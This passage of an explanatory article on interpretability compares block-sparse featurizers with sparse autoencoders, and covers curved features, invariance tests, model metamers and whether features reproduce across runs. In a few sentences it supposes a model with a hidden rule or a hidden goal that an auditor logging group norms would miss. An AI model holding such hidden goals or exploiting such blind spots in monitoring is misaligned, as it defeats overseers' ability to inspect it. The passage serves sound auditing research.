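which doesn't depend on θ, just as the energy model's output doesn't depend on phase. The variable inside the group is different, though. A complex cell is selective for orientation and ignores phase, while the norm of the curve group ignores orientation. In this respect the group is more like the steerable filters that ISA could have learned from photographs but mostly didn't. A BSF also keeps the position within the group, where a complex cell discards it.

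### How many dimensions does a visual feature use?

DINOv3 is a much newer vision model that learned from images without labels. In its last layer, Fel and colleagues found groups for objects and textures, as well as for the lighting of a scene. There is no known set of features to compare these with, so they compared BSFs with SAEs by the same description length that they used to compare block sizes. If the code has G groups, of which k are active, the number of bits per activation is

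L = log₂ C(G, k) + L(coordinates) + L(remaining error) + L(dictionary)/N.

C(G, k) is the number of ways to choose k groups out of G, and N is the number of activations that share the dictionary. Suppose 10 of 1,000 three-dimensional groups are active. There are about 2.6 × 10²³ ways to choose 10 groups, so specifying which ones are active takes 78 bits. For an SAE with the same number of directions, specifying which 30 of the 3,000 are active takes 239 bits. Both codes have 30 active coordinates, but the grouped code needs 161 fewer bits to specify which ones they are.

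Each coordinate takes ½ log₂(σ²/δ) bits, where σ² is its variance and δ is the squared error we are willing to accept. If the variance is 16 times δ, each coordinate takes 2 bits and all 30 take 60 bits in either code. The same formula gives the number of bits needed to correct the remaining error. Here the SAE has an advantage, because it can choose any 30 directions and so may leave less error than a code that must choose them three at a time. For a layer of 768 dimensions and 100 million activations, the dictionary adds only about 0.3 bits per activation with either method.

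To choose δ, Fel and colleagues made the activations gradually coarser and measured how well simple classifiers could still use them. Performance at recognising and outlining objects hardly fell until about 20 per cent of the variance was gone, but depth estimation worsened after only about 10 per cent.

The Grassmannian BSF did best with groups of two to four dimensions at the 20 per cent level, but the vanilla BSF did best with one to three, so in some settings a single direction was as good as any group. Fel and colleagues caution that the minima are shallow and trust the direction of the effect more than any exact size. Another reason for caution is that each of their curves keeps the number of groups fixed as the groups grow, so a code with groups of three has three times as many directions as the SAE on the same curve. The 161-bit saving from grouping comes from a different comparison,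 between codes of equal size.

Fel and colleagues estimate how many dimensions a group uses by its stable rank, which is the group's total variance divided by the variance along its strongest direction. If three directions have equal variance and the rest have none, the stable rank is 3. When groups could have up to 16 dimensions, the average stable rank levelled off at about 3, which Fel and colleagues take as the typical dimension of a feature in DINOv3.

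The effective rank, which depends on how evenly the variance is spread, was roughly 10 for the vanilla and Grassmannian BSFs at 16 dimensions, and less than 3 for the group lasso version. It can differ from the stable rank for the same group. For example, a group with a variance of 8 along one direction and 1 along each of 15 others has a stable rank of 2.9 and an effective rank of 11.2. "About three dimensions" thus describes the strongest variation in these groups and doesn't mean that the other 13 dimensions have no variance.

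A group may also capture only part of a feature, or several features at once. Jerpelea and Ananthram (2026), in *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers*, trained Grassmannian BSFs on artificial shapes much like those Fel and colleagues had used. On average, a single group recovered 77 per cent of a feature's variance, compared with 36 per cent for an SAE of the same size. But some features were split between two groups, which held nearly perpendicular parts of the shape, even when there were exactly as many groups as features. In other cases, one three-dimensional group held up to three separate one-dimensional features.

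Splitting a feature across groups makes its dimension look too small, and merging it with others makes it look too large. A group that combines three unrelated one-dimensional features can have a stable rank of 3 without containing any three-dimensional feature. The indices of Engels and colleagues could detect such a group, because its parts would be independent or active at different times. Jerpelea and Ananthram also gave a BSF groups of several sizes, hoping that each feature would be captured by a group of the right size, but all four selection rules failed. In DINOv3 and CLIP, a model trained on images with captions, they had to remove quite a few groups at once to see the effect of one feature.

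### How single-direction SAEs break up curves in language models

Clustering SAE directions by similarity, as Engels and colleagues did, may have missed many curved features. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three ways an SAE can represent a curve. In compact capture, a few directions span the curve's subspace and are all active at every point on the curve. In shattering, each direction is active on only one stretch of the curve. In dilution, which falls between the two, many overlapping directions are active and no small set of them is enough to represent the curve.

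One study trained five kinds of SAE on layer 19 of Llama3.1-8B and examined known curves, including weekdays, colours, temperatures and years. For each curve, it added SAE directions one at a time, always taking the one that explained the most remaining variance. If an SAE had captured a three-dimensional shape compactly, three directions would have been enough. But the explained variance kept rising well past the shape's dimension, which indicates dilution, meaning that the SAE spread the shape over more directions than necessary. On the curve of years, most SAEs had some directions for the last digit, each active for one year in ten, and others with information about the decade. An auditor who looked at only one last-digit direction would see a preference for years ending in 7, for example, and not a representation of time.

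Bhalla and colleagues then asked how to reunite such directions. They borrowed the Ising model from physics. Let sᵢ be 1 if direction i is active and −1 if it isn't. The model assigns each pattern of activity a probability

p(s) ∝ exp(Σ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ + Σ hᵢsᵢ),

where the first sum runs over pairs. The terms hᵢ account for how often each direction is active, and Jᵢⱼ measures the direct link between two directions. A positive J means that they tend to be active together, and a negative one that they exclude each other. Either kind of strong link can place two directions in the same group. Negative links can therefore reunite the weekdays, which a map of co-activity on single tokens would tend to separate.

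Of the five measures compared, two separated the known features best: the Ising links and how often one direction is active when another is. Similarity between directions failed to separate them. The comparison covered only three features, with three directions each. Applied to a whole SAE, the Ising method recovered known features such as temperature and colour. It also found a new one, for the degree of measurement uncertainty in scientific texts. Bhalla and colleagues still regard regrouping as a workaround, since many directions respond to more than one thing, which makes the links less clear.

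### Groups learned directly from language models

Dalili and Mahdavi's subspace-aware SAE learns its groups during training. They compared it on GPT-2 with three SAEs whose features are single directions. Every model had 24,576 directions, with about 120 active at a time. The subspace-aware SAE arranged its directions into 4,096 groups of six, with 20 groups active at a time.

| Measurement on GPT-2 | Groups of six | Best single-direction SAE |
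| --- | --- | --- |
| Prediction quality kept after reconstruction | 98.7% | 99.7% |
| Absorption of first-letter features (lower is better) | 11.3% | 25.3% |
| Absorption of concept families (lower is better) | 23.9% | 46.4% |
| Identifying the member of a family | 86.2% | 68.9% |
| Accuracy of written descriptions | 83.2% | 88.4% |

Absorption happens when the main directions for a property are weak or inactive and other directions represent it instead. For example, an SAE may have a feature for words beginning with S that fails on particular words because more specific features represent the first letter instead. The first-letter test is the fairer of the two because it treated every direction separately in all the models. For the concept families, such as weekdays, colours and countries, Dalili and Mahdavi scored a whole group as one unit but each SAE direction on its own.

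The fourth row measures how well a simple classifier can identify the weekday or country present from at most six coordinates. One group has six coordinates and so fits within that limit, but an SAE that splits the months among a dozen directions would need more than six to cover them all. The score therefore measures how concentrated the information is, and the SAE may contain just as much in total. In Mistral 7B, 12 SAE directions made up 28 per cent of the activity that Dalili and Mahdavi traced to month names, while two groups made up 67 per cent.

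They also intervened on one group for months and one for weekdays in Mistral. In prompts where the next word should be a month, removing the activation's component in the month group's subspace lowered the total probability of month names from 86 to 41 per cent. Adding the group's direction to unrelated prompts raised it from 6 to 79 per cent. Intervening on the weekday group had similar effects, while adding random vectors of the same length had almost none. The groups therefore affect the model's output, but about half of the probability remained after the removal, so the model must have other ways to predict a month.

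It's less clear that each group is a single feature. One group in GPT-2 responds to days, months, years and seasons, each in its own region. Since a word normally belongs to only one of these categories, the group looks more like a mixture than an irreducible feature. The advantage also depended on group size. When groups had two dimensions instead of six, absorption of concept families rose from 23.9 to 43.4 per cent, close to the best single-direction SAE. Two dimensions are enough for a circle of months, so part of the benefit of larger groups probably comes from putting related concepts together.

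Huang and Hahn looked for much larger groups, of at least 32 dimensions, by minimising the distance between neighbouring activations. They tested the groups in GPT-2 using known mechanisms in which information such as the previous token or the last digits of a year must pass through a certain layer. They replaced the part of the activation belonging to one group at a time with its value from another input. If a group corresponds to a variable in the mechanism, replacing that group's part should produce nearly all of the effect.

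The Gini coefficient, better known as a measure of income inequality, measures this concentration. It is 0 if all groups have the same effect, and 0.9 if one of ten groups has the entire effect. Across five tests, Huang and Hahn's groups averaged 0.71, clusters of SAE directions 0.56 and random groups 0.21. Before adjustment for group size and variance, the SAE clusters scored higher than Huang and Hahn's groups in two of the five tests. The 0.71 average is also somewhat inflated, because Huang and Hahn used the same tests to choose their settings.

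When GPT-2 processed a sentence about permissions, four groups of dimensions in one layer separately represented the current token "a", the previous token "under", the position in the text and the topic. Huang and Hahn also tested two models with about two billion parameters on a prompt that contradicted their stored knowledge. The prompt stated that Max Planck had won the Nobel Prize in Literature and then asked for the field. One group of 256 dimensions in Qwen2.5-1.5B affected the answer from stored knowledge ("Physics"), and another of 64 dimensions affected the answer from the prompt. Baseline methods mostly found groups that affected both. The success of such large groups is weak evidence about whether features usually have two or three dimensions.

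### The case for single directions

An SAE that reconstructs activations well has preserved the shape of every curve in them, even if it has split a curve among several directions. Researchers can then regroup the directions for the few features they care about. On Jerpelea and Ananthram's artificial data, regrouping raised an SAE's recovery from 36 to as much as 65 per cent, not far below the BSF's 77. When features tended to occur together, regrouping reached at most 59 per cent because it joined directions that merely appeared in the same inputs, while the BSF stayed at 77.

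Single directions are also easier to describe, as the last row of the table shows. A group that covers all the months and seasons needs a longer description and an explanation of what positions within it mean. For a feature that is either present or absent, a group's extra dimensions add nothing and can let unrelated features merge. Large projects still use single directions, including *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026).

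The right choice depends on how many features are curved, and there is little evidence on this. Researchers tend to test weekdays, months, colours and years because their order is known in advance. These may be the most curved concepts in language, and we can't infer from success on them what to expect for deception or a hidden goal, where nobody knows which positions to look for.

### How far the vision results carry over

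Edges, curves and lighting vary continuously, and neighbouring patches of an image usually show similar values. On DINOv3, maps of where features are active were about five times smoother with groups of four directions than with single directions. Text changes abruptly from one word to the next, so a language model's features should be less likely to form smooth, evenly filled shapes.

BSFs work in at least one other setting. *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) applied them to networks that control robots using images and instructions. It reports groups for the robot's own posture, the state of the task and progress through an episode. A single group with three coordinates also reconstructed a helix. But posture and progress are also continuous quantities, so this extends the result to more physical variables but not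 to abstract ones.

Dalili and Mahdavi's results support choosing whole groups by their norm in language models, but they don't support reusing the group size that worked for vision. Groups of two to four gave the shortest descriptions of DINOv3, while in GPT-2 groups of six clearly beat groups of two at keeping a concept family together. Anyone training a BSF on a language model would have to measure the best group size again and check, with something like Engels and colleagues' indices, whether larger groups hold higher-dimensional features or just more features.

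## Does a steady group norm show that the network is invariant?

A BSF selects groups by their norms, so an auditor who wants one number per feature will probably log the norms. If a norm stays the same while some property of the input changes, calling the network invariant to that property could mean three things: that this one norm is constant, that the layer has lost information about the property, or that the network's output doesn't depend on it.

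Loss of information is the strongest of these claims. If two inputs produce identical activations throughout a layer, and everything the network computes afterwards goes through that layer, then every norm in the layer is the same for both inputs, and so is the output. But a steady norm or a steady output doesn't show that information has been lost, because either can stay the same while the other changes, and in both cases the layer still contains the information.

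### Monday and Thursday on one circle

Suppose a network stores the seven weekdays at equal distances around a circle of radius 3, and a group of two directions spans the circle's plane. If Monday is at (3, 0), Thursday is at about (−2.70, 1.30). Both points have a norm of 3, but they are 5.85 apart, almost the full width of the circle.

Later layers receive the point itself, not just its distance from the centre. A neuron with weights of −0.90 and 0.43 on the two coordinates computes 3 for Thursday, −2.70 for Monday and at most 1.87 for any other day. With a threshold of 2.4, it is active only on Thursdays. If the model had a hidden rule for Thursdays, the rule could depend on this neuron, but a log of the group's norm would still show 3 every day.

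The auditor therefore has to log the position too. The axes inside a group are arbitrary, so the raw coordinates are awkward to use. Fel and colleagues instead apply principal component analysis to a group's contributions and describe each position along the resulting components. On an image, they show the norm as a single-colour heat map and the position as a hue. In a group for rabbit faces, the nose and the eyes occupy different regions, which a map of the norm alone might not show.

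The output can also stay the same while the position changes. A model should answer yes whether it is asked if Monday is the name of a day or if Thursday is, although its activations differ. It should give different answers when asked which day comes after each. An experiment on outputs therefore supports invariance only for the kind of question it used.

### What a test of invariance has to specify

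A test of invariance needs a property to vary, a range to vary it over, a stimulus to start from and a baseline for comparison. Goodfellow, Le and colleagues (2009), in *Measuring Invariances in Deep Networks*, combined all four in a score for single units. They set a threshold for each unit so that it fires on 1 per cent of random inputs, which is its global firing rate G. They then took the inputs that excited the unit most, transformed each one by limited amounts and measured how often the unit still fired. This is the local firing rate L, and the score is

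S = L/G.

A unit that fires on everything has L = G = 1, so its score, L/G, is only 1. A unit with G = 0.01 that keeps firing through every transformation has L = 1 and scores 100.

In one version of the test, Goodfellow and colleagues varied the phase or orientation of gratings. In another, they used natural videos at 60 frames per second and compared each patch with the patch in the same place up to five frames earlier or later. They applied both versions to a two-layer network that tolerates small shifts by design, because it pools neighbouring copies of the same filter.

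| Property varied | First layer | Second layer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Phase of a grating | 68.7 | 95.3 |
| Orientation of a grating | 52.3 | 77.8 |
| Position, in natural video | 15.2 | 23.0 |
| Rotation in depth, in natural video | 10.7 | 19.3 |

The second layer looks almost perfectly tolerant of shifts in a grating but much less tolerant of shifts in a film. Both tests move a pattern across the receptive field, but a moving scene also brings new content into the field, and the two tests set the 1 per cent threshold on different random inputs. Because of these differences, neither score is a definitive measure of the layer's invariance to position.

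Averages can hide trade-offs as well. In networks of stacked autoencoders without pooling, the mean score rose modestly with depth, but the deeper networks had gained tolerance to rotation and lost a little tolerance to movement. Goodfellow and colleagues also averaged only the best-scoring fifth of the units in this comparison. A useful network might represent an object's position with some units and its identity with others, so including every unit would lower the network's score because of units that are supposed to change.

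The norm of the weekday group could score the maximum of 100, since it might stay above its threshold on all seven days and below it on nearly all other text. The score measures how steady a response is, and it can't detect information missing from the response. *Invariance Measures for Neural Networks* (Quiroga, Torrents-Barrena and colleagues, 2023) later proposed measures that apply to the internal representation of any neural network. The auditor still has to decide whether to apply a measure to the norm, the position or the whole layer.

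### A norm that follows the light

Hyvärinen and Hoyer tested each group by starting from the grating that excited it most and changing one property at a time. Fel and colleagues ran a similar sweep on DINOv3, using rendered scenes whose lighting they controlled exactly. They moved a simulated sun around each of twelve three-dimensional models, at elevations from 15 to 90 degrees. They then ranked the groups by how consistently their contributions varied with the lighting across all the objects.

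Of the two groups that stood out, one tracked luminance (the amount of sunlight reaching the object) and the other the amount of cast shadow. At every height of the sun, the norm of the luminance group rose and fell with the true luminance. Both groups were active for all twelve objects.

It makes little sense to call a group "invariant" without naming the property it is invariant to, because the phase sweep and the lighting sweep use the norm in opposite ways. A good result in the phase sweep is a flat curve, whereas in the lighting sweep the curve should match the luminance and not depend on the object's identity.

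The lighting result also lacks the usual separation between norm and position. The norm measures the amount of light, but the position inside the group also orders the degree of illumination. A low norm could mean that the scene is dark or that the group isn't responding to lighting at all.

Fel and colleagues picked these groups out of thousands because they responded consistently to light across these objects. Their consistency on the same objects is therefore partly a result of the selection, and new objects would be a stronger test.

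A norm can also follow the light for every object and still depend on the object. Suppose the norm is 1, 2 and 3 for a teapot at three increasing light levels, and 2, 3 and 4 for a cow at the same levels. It follows the light in both cases, but a norm of 3 could come from a brightly lit teapot or a moderately lit cow. Establishing that the norm is invariant to the object requires comparing different objects at the same light level.

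### Networks built from group norms

Researchers use the BSF to analyse DINOv3, but the network itself computes with the full activation. Other networks pass on only the norms. Quoc Le, who had worked on the invariance score, built two of the best known with different groups of colleagues. In 2011 they stacked layers of ISA to recognise human actions in video. In 2012 they trained a much larger network on ten million images from YouTube, with pooling units that took the square root of a sum of squares over a small neighbourhood, as in topographic ICA. Without any labels, it learned a unit that responded selectively to faces and kept responding when the faces were shifted, resized or rotated in depth.

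In such a network, the position within a group can't be recovered in the next layer from that group's norm alone, but it may be recoverable from several norms together. In *Signal Recovery from Pooling Representations*, Bruna, Szlam and LeCun (2013) describe the norm as "what" and the position as "where", and ask when enough norms determine the positions.

For example, suppose a layer computes the coordinates of the point (2, 1) but passes on only their absolute values, 2 and 1. Four points fit these values: (2, 1), (2, −1), (−2, 1) and (−2, −1). If a third filter sums the coordinates and the layer also passes on the absolute value of that sum, 3, only (2, 1) and (−2, −1) remain, because the other two points would give 1. Together, the three values determine the point up to an overall sign, even though each has lost its own sign.

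Bruna and colleagues prove that the same happens with larger groups. For an input with N dimensions, the norms of 2N − 1 groups of random directions determine the input up to its sign with probability one. This holds for groups of any size, but group size affects how well the reconstruction withstands noise. In experiments on handwritten digits and image patches, standard algorithms could recover the inputs from pooled values.

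The main ISA run on photographs had 40 norms for 160 dimensions, far fewer than the 319 in the theorem. Even taken together, those norms lose information, because 40 numbers can't determine 160. A layer of DINOv3 has 768 dimensions, for which 1,535 groups are enough, and Fel and colleagues trained BSFs with 4,096 to 32,768 groups. If the learned directions behaved like random ones, the norms of all the groups, recorded before the BSF sets the weak ones to zero, would determine the activation up to its sign, but the norms of just the 8 to 64 groups that stay active would not. Whether a layer has lost a property depends on everything the layer passes on, so a single steady norm is little evidence that it has.

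### Moving within a group

Fel and colleagues tested whether a network's output depends on the position by changing the position in Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL), which generates an image from a text prompt by removing noise in steps. They trained a Grassmannian BSF on SDXL's activations, and one of the groups they found consisted of 16 directions for pretzels. They then prompted SDXL for a pretzel and ran four steps while holding the group's contribution at a value it had taken on a real input. Changing this value changed how the pretzels were twisted, braided and knotted.

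To explore a group more systematically, they used a Kohonen self-organizing map to fit a flexible grid to the positions that the group takes. They generated one image for each point of the grid, and neighbouring images tended to look alike. Hats varied in the angle of the brim, the shape of the crown and the direction they faced. Cups of coffee varied in the milk pattern, the placement of the spoon and the design of the cup. The two axes of the grid did not correspond to two separate properties.

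If SDXL responded only to the norm, moving within the group at a fixed norm would not change the image. Fel and colleagues' experiment doesn't quite test this, because values taken from real inputs can differ in norm as well as in position. They also present the results as example images, without measuring how much the images changed or comparing the changes with those from equally large movements outside the group. A better test would fix the norm and change only the direction. Engels and colleagues came closer when they varied both radius and angle on Mistral's weekday circle. Even then, an output that depends on the position doesn't show that later layers use the group's geometry, as Llama's base-10 addition with months illustrates.

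An intervention that has no effect is harder to interpret. The network may not use the property, or it may get the same information from somewhere else, as Mistral seems to have done when Dalili and Mahdavi removed its month group. An auditor who moves one group and sees no change in the output has learned only that this group isn't necessary for that prompt, which is a much weaker finding than invariance.

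### Inputs that a network cannot tell apart

Sweeps can only test properties that the experimenter thought to vary. *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (Feather, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) instead uses the network to determine what varies. In colour vision, metamers are physically different lights that look identical. A model metamer is an input that produces nearly the same activations as a natural image or sound at a chosen stage of a network.

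To make a metamer, Feather and colleagues recorded the activations that a natural image produced at that stage. They then started with an image of white noise and changed its pixels to reduce the distance between the two sets of activations. Because they matched the whole stage and not only some norms, later stages received almost the same input for both images. The match is never exact, so they accepted a metamer only if its match was much closer than that between random pairs of natural inputs on three measures, and if the network put it in the same class as the original.

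They then asked people to sort the images into 16 categories. Metamers from early stages resembled the originals and were easy to recognise. People did hardly better than chance (about 6 per cent) on metamers from the last stages of ten standard vision networks, while the networks classified these metamers as reliably as the natural images. Many of these metamers looked like noise. Speech-recognition networks and vision networks trained without labels gave the same result.

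A network can pass every test with shifted and rotated objects and still respond the same way to a photograph and to a patch that looks like noise. This is close to the strongest kind of invariance, in which a whole stage loses information, and it covers changes nobody would have included in a sweep of test images.

Part of the problem comes from training. In adversarial training, a network learns from images altered slightly to make it fail. Feather and colleagues found that this training made late-stage metamers easier for people to recognise, though never as easy as natural images. Training with random alterations of the same size did not help. But among 25 adversarially trained networks, resistance to adversarial alterations did not significantly predict how recognisable the metamers were. A network can become more resistant to these small alterations and still treat very different images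 as equivalent.

Other networks also usually failed to recognise a standard network's late-layer metamers. When they succeeded, people tended to succeed too. Feather and colleagues conclude that much of the mismatch comes from invariances that are specific to one network and not needed for the task. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) supports this. Late-layer metamers of single networks were again unrecognisable, but an image optimised for several networks, by switching between them every few steps, could look natural.

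Some of the images a network confuses look like noise, but it is still unclear how common these unrecognisable metamers are. Feather and colleagues acknowledge that their search may not sample the possible metamers evenly. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) used a gradient-free search on late layers of standard networks. Other networks recognised the resulting images far more often than they recognised metamers, although these images differed more from the original.

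A newer study handles the baseline especially well. Ono, Yamashita and colleagues (2026), in *Family-Constrained Metamers Reveal Symmetric and Antisymmetric Organization of Visual Encoding Models*, used 80 vision networks from 15 families of architecture to predict brain scans of people looking at photographs. They generated 9,000 metamers, each matched to the predictions of all the models in one family, and tested them on the other families. They defined the error as

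e = (mean squared difference between metamer and original) / (mean squared difference between two distinct images),

where both differences are between predicted brain responses. An error of 0 means identical predictions, and an error of 1 means that the metamer and the original differ as much as two different photographs do on average. The mean error was 0.087 for the family that a metamer was made for and 0.413 for other families. The first figure is low by construction. The second shows that changes which barely affect one family's predictions can affect another's by two fifths of the squared difference between unrelated images.

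The same scale works for the weekdays. The squared distance between two different days on the circle averages 21, and between Monday and Thursday it is 34.2, which gives a position error of 1.6. Monday and Thursday are therefore further apart than most pairs of days, but their norms are equal.

*Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks* (2025) extends the method from images and sounds to networks that process graphs. Metamers may be harder to make for language models, because a search can't change a word slightly the way it can change a pixel's brightness. An auditor would have to substitute whole words, or adjust the vectors that represent them and risk ending up with vectors that match no real text. The comparison would also have to include the activations at every token, because a later layer could get "Thursday" from an earlier word even if the activations at the current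 token were identical.

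## Do repeated runs find the same features?

Feather and colleagues found that a network can have invariances that other networks trained for the same task don't share. The features researchers extract from a single network can likewise be peculiar to one run of the extraction method. Hyvärinen and colleagues had already noted this problem for images in their 2001 paper on topographic ICA. They wrote that a run of ICA returns only an "arbitrarily chosen subset" of the possible components, and that this subset changes with the starting point because each run stops at a local optimum of its objective.

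Suppose an auditor finds a suspicious feature in one run but not in the next. The second run may have missed it or represented the same part of the activation space with different directions, or the feature may have been an accident of the first run. The auditor can't tell which happened from a simple comparison of directions.

### What ISA can identify

Some disagreement between ISA runs is harmless, because the data determine at most the subspace that a group's filters span, and the choice of filters within that subspace is arbitrary.

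Theis, in *Towards a general independent subspace analysis*, worked out when the subspaces themselves are unique. The method takes a list of random numbers X and looks for an invertible matrix W that splits it into independent groups,

WX = (S₁, …, S_k).

Each group must be irreducible, which here means that no linear change of coordinates can split off a smaller part that is independent of the rest. Without this condition, anyone could merge two independent groups and count the result as one. By Theis's theorem, if X has a finite covariance and no independent component is Gaussian, the decomposition is unique except for the order of the groups and an invertible transformation inside each group. Any Gaussian components form one part whose inner axes are arbitrary. *Independent subspace analysis is unique, given irreducibility* (2007) also makes irreducibility the key condition and does not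 restrict the group sizes.

Hyvärinen and Hoyer's ISA gives every group the same preset size. Theis warns that the decomposition is then unique only if the data consist of independent groups of that size. Otherwise the method returns groups that are as independent as possible, which depend on the algorithm and how it measures independence. Theis mixed a two-dimensional component with a one-dimensional one and ran three standard ICA algorithms 100 times each. None of them ever recovered the original mixing matrix, because the data did not have three independent directions. Two of the algorithms still separated the two components, and differed from the original only in the axes they chose within the two-dimensional one.

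The theorem is less reassuring about real data. If everything in X depends slightly on everything else, the only irreducible group is the whole space, so the decomposition is unique but useless. Photographs may come close to this, since the energies of different ISA groups remain correlated. Language models may too, since "December" and "Christmas" tend to occur together. The theorem also assumes that W is invertible, so it doesn't cover superposition.

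### The same plane with different axes

Suppose a network stores a feature in a plane. One run learns directions at 0 and 90 degrees, and another at 60 and 150 degrees. Researchers usually compare directions by their cosine similarity and count two features as the same if the similarity is at least 0.7, which means the angle between them is at most about 45.6 degrees.

The first run's direction at 0 degrees has a cosine of 0.5 with the second run's direction at 60 degrees and −0.87 with the one at 150. Its best match is 0.5, so the second run seems to have lost the feature. The first run's direction at 90 degrees matches the one at 60, with a cosine of 0.87. By this measure, half of the first run's features reappeared, although both runs span the same plane.

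The sign matters here because an SAE's feature strengths can't be negative, so a direction and its opposite are two different features. If a method's outputs could be negative, it would be reasonable to ignore the sign, and the direction at 0 degrees would then match the one at 150.

A better comparison for groups uses the subspaces. If one group has perpendicular unit directions a₁, …, a_b and the other has b₁, …, b_b, their overlap is

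(1/b) Σᵢⱼ (aᵢ·bⱼ)².

In the example, the four squared cosines are 0.25, 0.75, 0.75 and 0.25. They add up to 2, so the overlap is 1, as it is for any two groups that span the same subspace. Two random b-dimensional subspaces of a d-dimensional space have an average overlap of b/d. For planes in a 768-dimensional layer, this is less than 0.003.

Comparing single directions becomes more misleading as a feature gains dimensions. If two runs find the same plane but the second run's axes are rotated at random within it, a direction from the first run still has a match in the second about half the time. In a shared 16-dimensional subspace with 16 perpendicular directions, it has a match only about 1.4 per cent of the time. A large feature could therefore look almost completely irreproducible even if every run found its subspace.

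### Ninety-six runs on GPT-2

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) looked for this effect in a real network. They trained 96 Top-K SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features, with 64 active at a time. All runs used the same activations in the same order and differed only in the seed. For each feature in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 contained a direction whose cosine similarity to it was at least 0.7. They called a feature stable if it reappeared in at least 95 per cent of the other runs and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5 per cent.

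On average, a feature reappeared in about 75 per cent of the other runs. About 52 per cent of the features were stable and 10 per cent unstable, with the rest in between. Gerasimov and colleagues found that removing randomly chosen unstable features did much less damage to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's prediction of the next word than removing randomly chosen stable ones, even when they removed four times as many. Automatic descriptions of unstable features mostly concerned spelling. Among features with good descriptions, the word "substring" appeared in 39 per cent of descriptions for unstable features and 11 per cent for stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4 per cent for unstable features and 32 per cent for stable ones.

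The unstable directions were unevenly distributed through the activation space. Gerasimov and colleagues trained a simple classifier to recognise unstable features in one SAE from their directions alone, and it worked almost as well on another SAE. The main directions of variation among one run's unstable features also accounted well for the unstable features of other runs. They conclude that much of the instability comes from runs learning different axes within a shared subspace.

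One test used artificial activations with 32 dimensions and 100 known features. Eighty features had directions of their own, and the other 20 lay in one plane. SAEs trained with different seeds found the 80 nearly every time, but a feature in the plane reappeared with a probability of only about 0.25. The subspace the SAEs learned for these 20 features was still much more similar between runs than expected by chance.

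This shows that crowding features into a small subspace is enough to make them unstable, but GPT-2 matches this case only loosely. Its unstable features had an effective rank of about 450 to 500 in a layer of 768 dimensions, compared with about 620 for an equal number of stable ones. That is over a hundred times the dimension of a typical BSF group in DINOv3. Even a random subspace of 450 dimensions would capture, on average, 59 per cent of a direction's squared length, so some agreement between runs is guaranteed. The classifier is stronger evidence of a common region. Neither result shows that the region consists of small groups like the circle of weekdays.

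The evenly filled plane in the rotated-axes example has no correct axes, but the plane in the artificial test contained 20 real features that the SAEs failed to separate. Gerasimov and colleagues partly recovered these features with an extra procedure that used the SAE's errors, but it required knowing how many features there were. A basis that looks arbitrary may therefore hide directions that the network uses. Gerasimov and colleagues caution that their results don't prove that every unstable feature arises this way. Which features count as unstable also depends on the two cut-offs.

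### Why the rates differ

Earlier results had suggested less agreement between runs. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) paired the features of two runs one to one to maximize their average cosine similarity. They did this separately for the encoder's directions, which detect a feature, and the decoder's, which rebuild the activation. A feature counted as shared only if both pairings gave it the same partner and both cosines were at least 0.7. Across nine runs on Pythia 160M, a small language model, about 35 per cent of a sparse autoencoder's features appeared in none of the other eight.

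Many features without a close match in the other run still had accurate descriptions. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, while the feature it was paired with in the other run responded to short pieces of longer words. A single run can therefore miss features that a person would find meaningful.

Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, used the decoder's directions alone, as Gerasimov and colleagues had, but trained only three SAEs per setting. They called a feature stable if it reappeared in both other runs.

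| Study and network | Features per SAE | What was counted | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Paulo and Belrose, Llama 3 8B | about 131,000 | Shared by two runs, encoder and decoder | 30% |
| Paulo and Belrose, Pythia 160M | 32,768 | Shared by two runs, encoder and decoder | 42% |
| Gerasimov and colleagues, GPT-2 | 16,384 | Average rate of reappearance, decoder only | 75% |
| Lim and colleagues, Pythia 70M | 8,192 | Found in all three runs, decoder only | 64% |

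The rates aren't directly comparable, because the studies differ in the network, the layer and the matching rule. Rates also vary with the settings within a study. In GPT-2, the share of unstable features in SAEs with 16,384 features fell from 22 per cent at layer 4 to 3 per cent at layer 10. All three studies found that runs agree less when more features can be active at once. Lim and colleagues found that 64 per cent of features were stable with 64 active at a time, but only 3.4 per cent with 256. With 256 active, 69 per cent of the features never fired, and only about 16 per cent of the rest were stable.

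SAEs that penalise the sum of feature strengths are more reproducible than Top-K SAEs. In the GPT-2 comparison by Gerasimov and colleagues, 81 per cent of the features in a sum-penalised SAE with about 62 active features were stable, and 0.3 per cent were unstable. But it reconstructed less of the variance than the Top-K version, 83 per cent compared with 89 per cent. Whitening the reconstruction error also made features more stable and the reconstruction worse.

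Repeated runs can agree closely and still find the wrong features. Principal component analysis returns the same directions on every run, yet most of the patterns it finds in photographs don't resemble what any known cell responds to. A method can be consistent because its objective strongly favours certain directions, whether or not the network uses them.

More training makes features more stable, up to a point. Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on between 10 million and 10 billion tokens, and the share of unstable features fell at first, then levelled off at around 8 per cent. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on smaller samples with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. In one setting on Gemma-2-2B, only 2 per cent of features strictly matched the reference after 5 million tokens, and 29 per cent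 after 50 million. Reconstruction was already close to the reference with far less data, so good reconstruction doesn't show that the features have settled.

Ghosh and colleagues also prove that two runs converge on the same features as the data grow, provided that each run gets close to the best solution and that all best solutions contain the same features. The theorem assumes the second condition, which means that the features are identifiable. This condition fails for an evenly filled plane, however much data there is, because every rotation of the axes is equally good.

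The published rates may also be too high because Gerasimov and colleagues, Lim and colleagues, and Paulo and Belrose each compared SAEs trained on the same data in the same order. Lim and colleagues acknowledge that this probably makes their runs easier to match, but they did not test the effect of changing the order.

### Larger dictionaries

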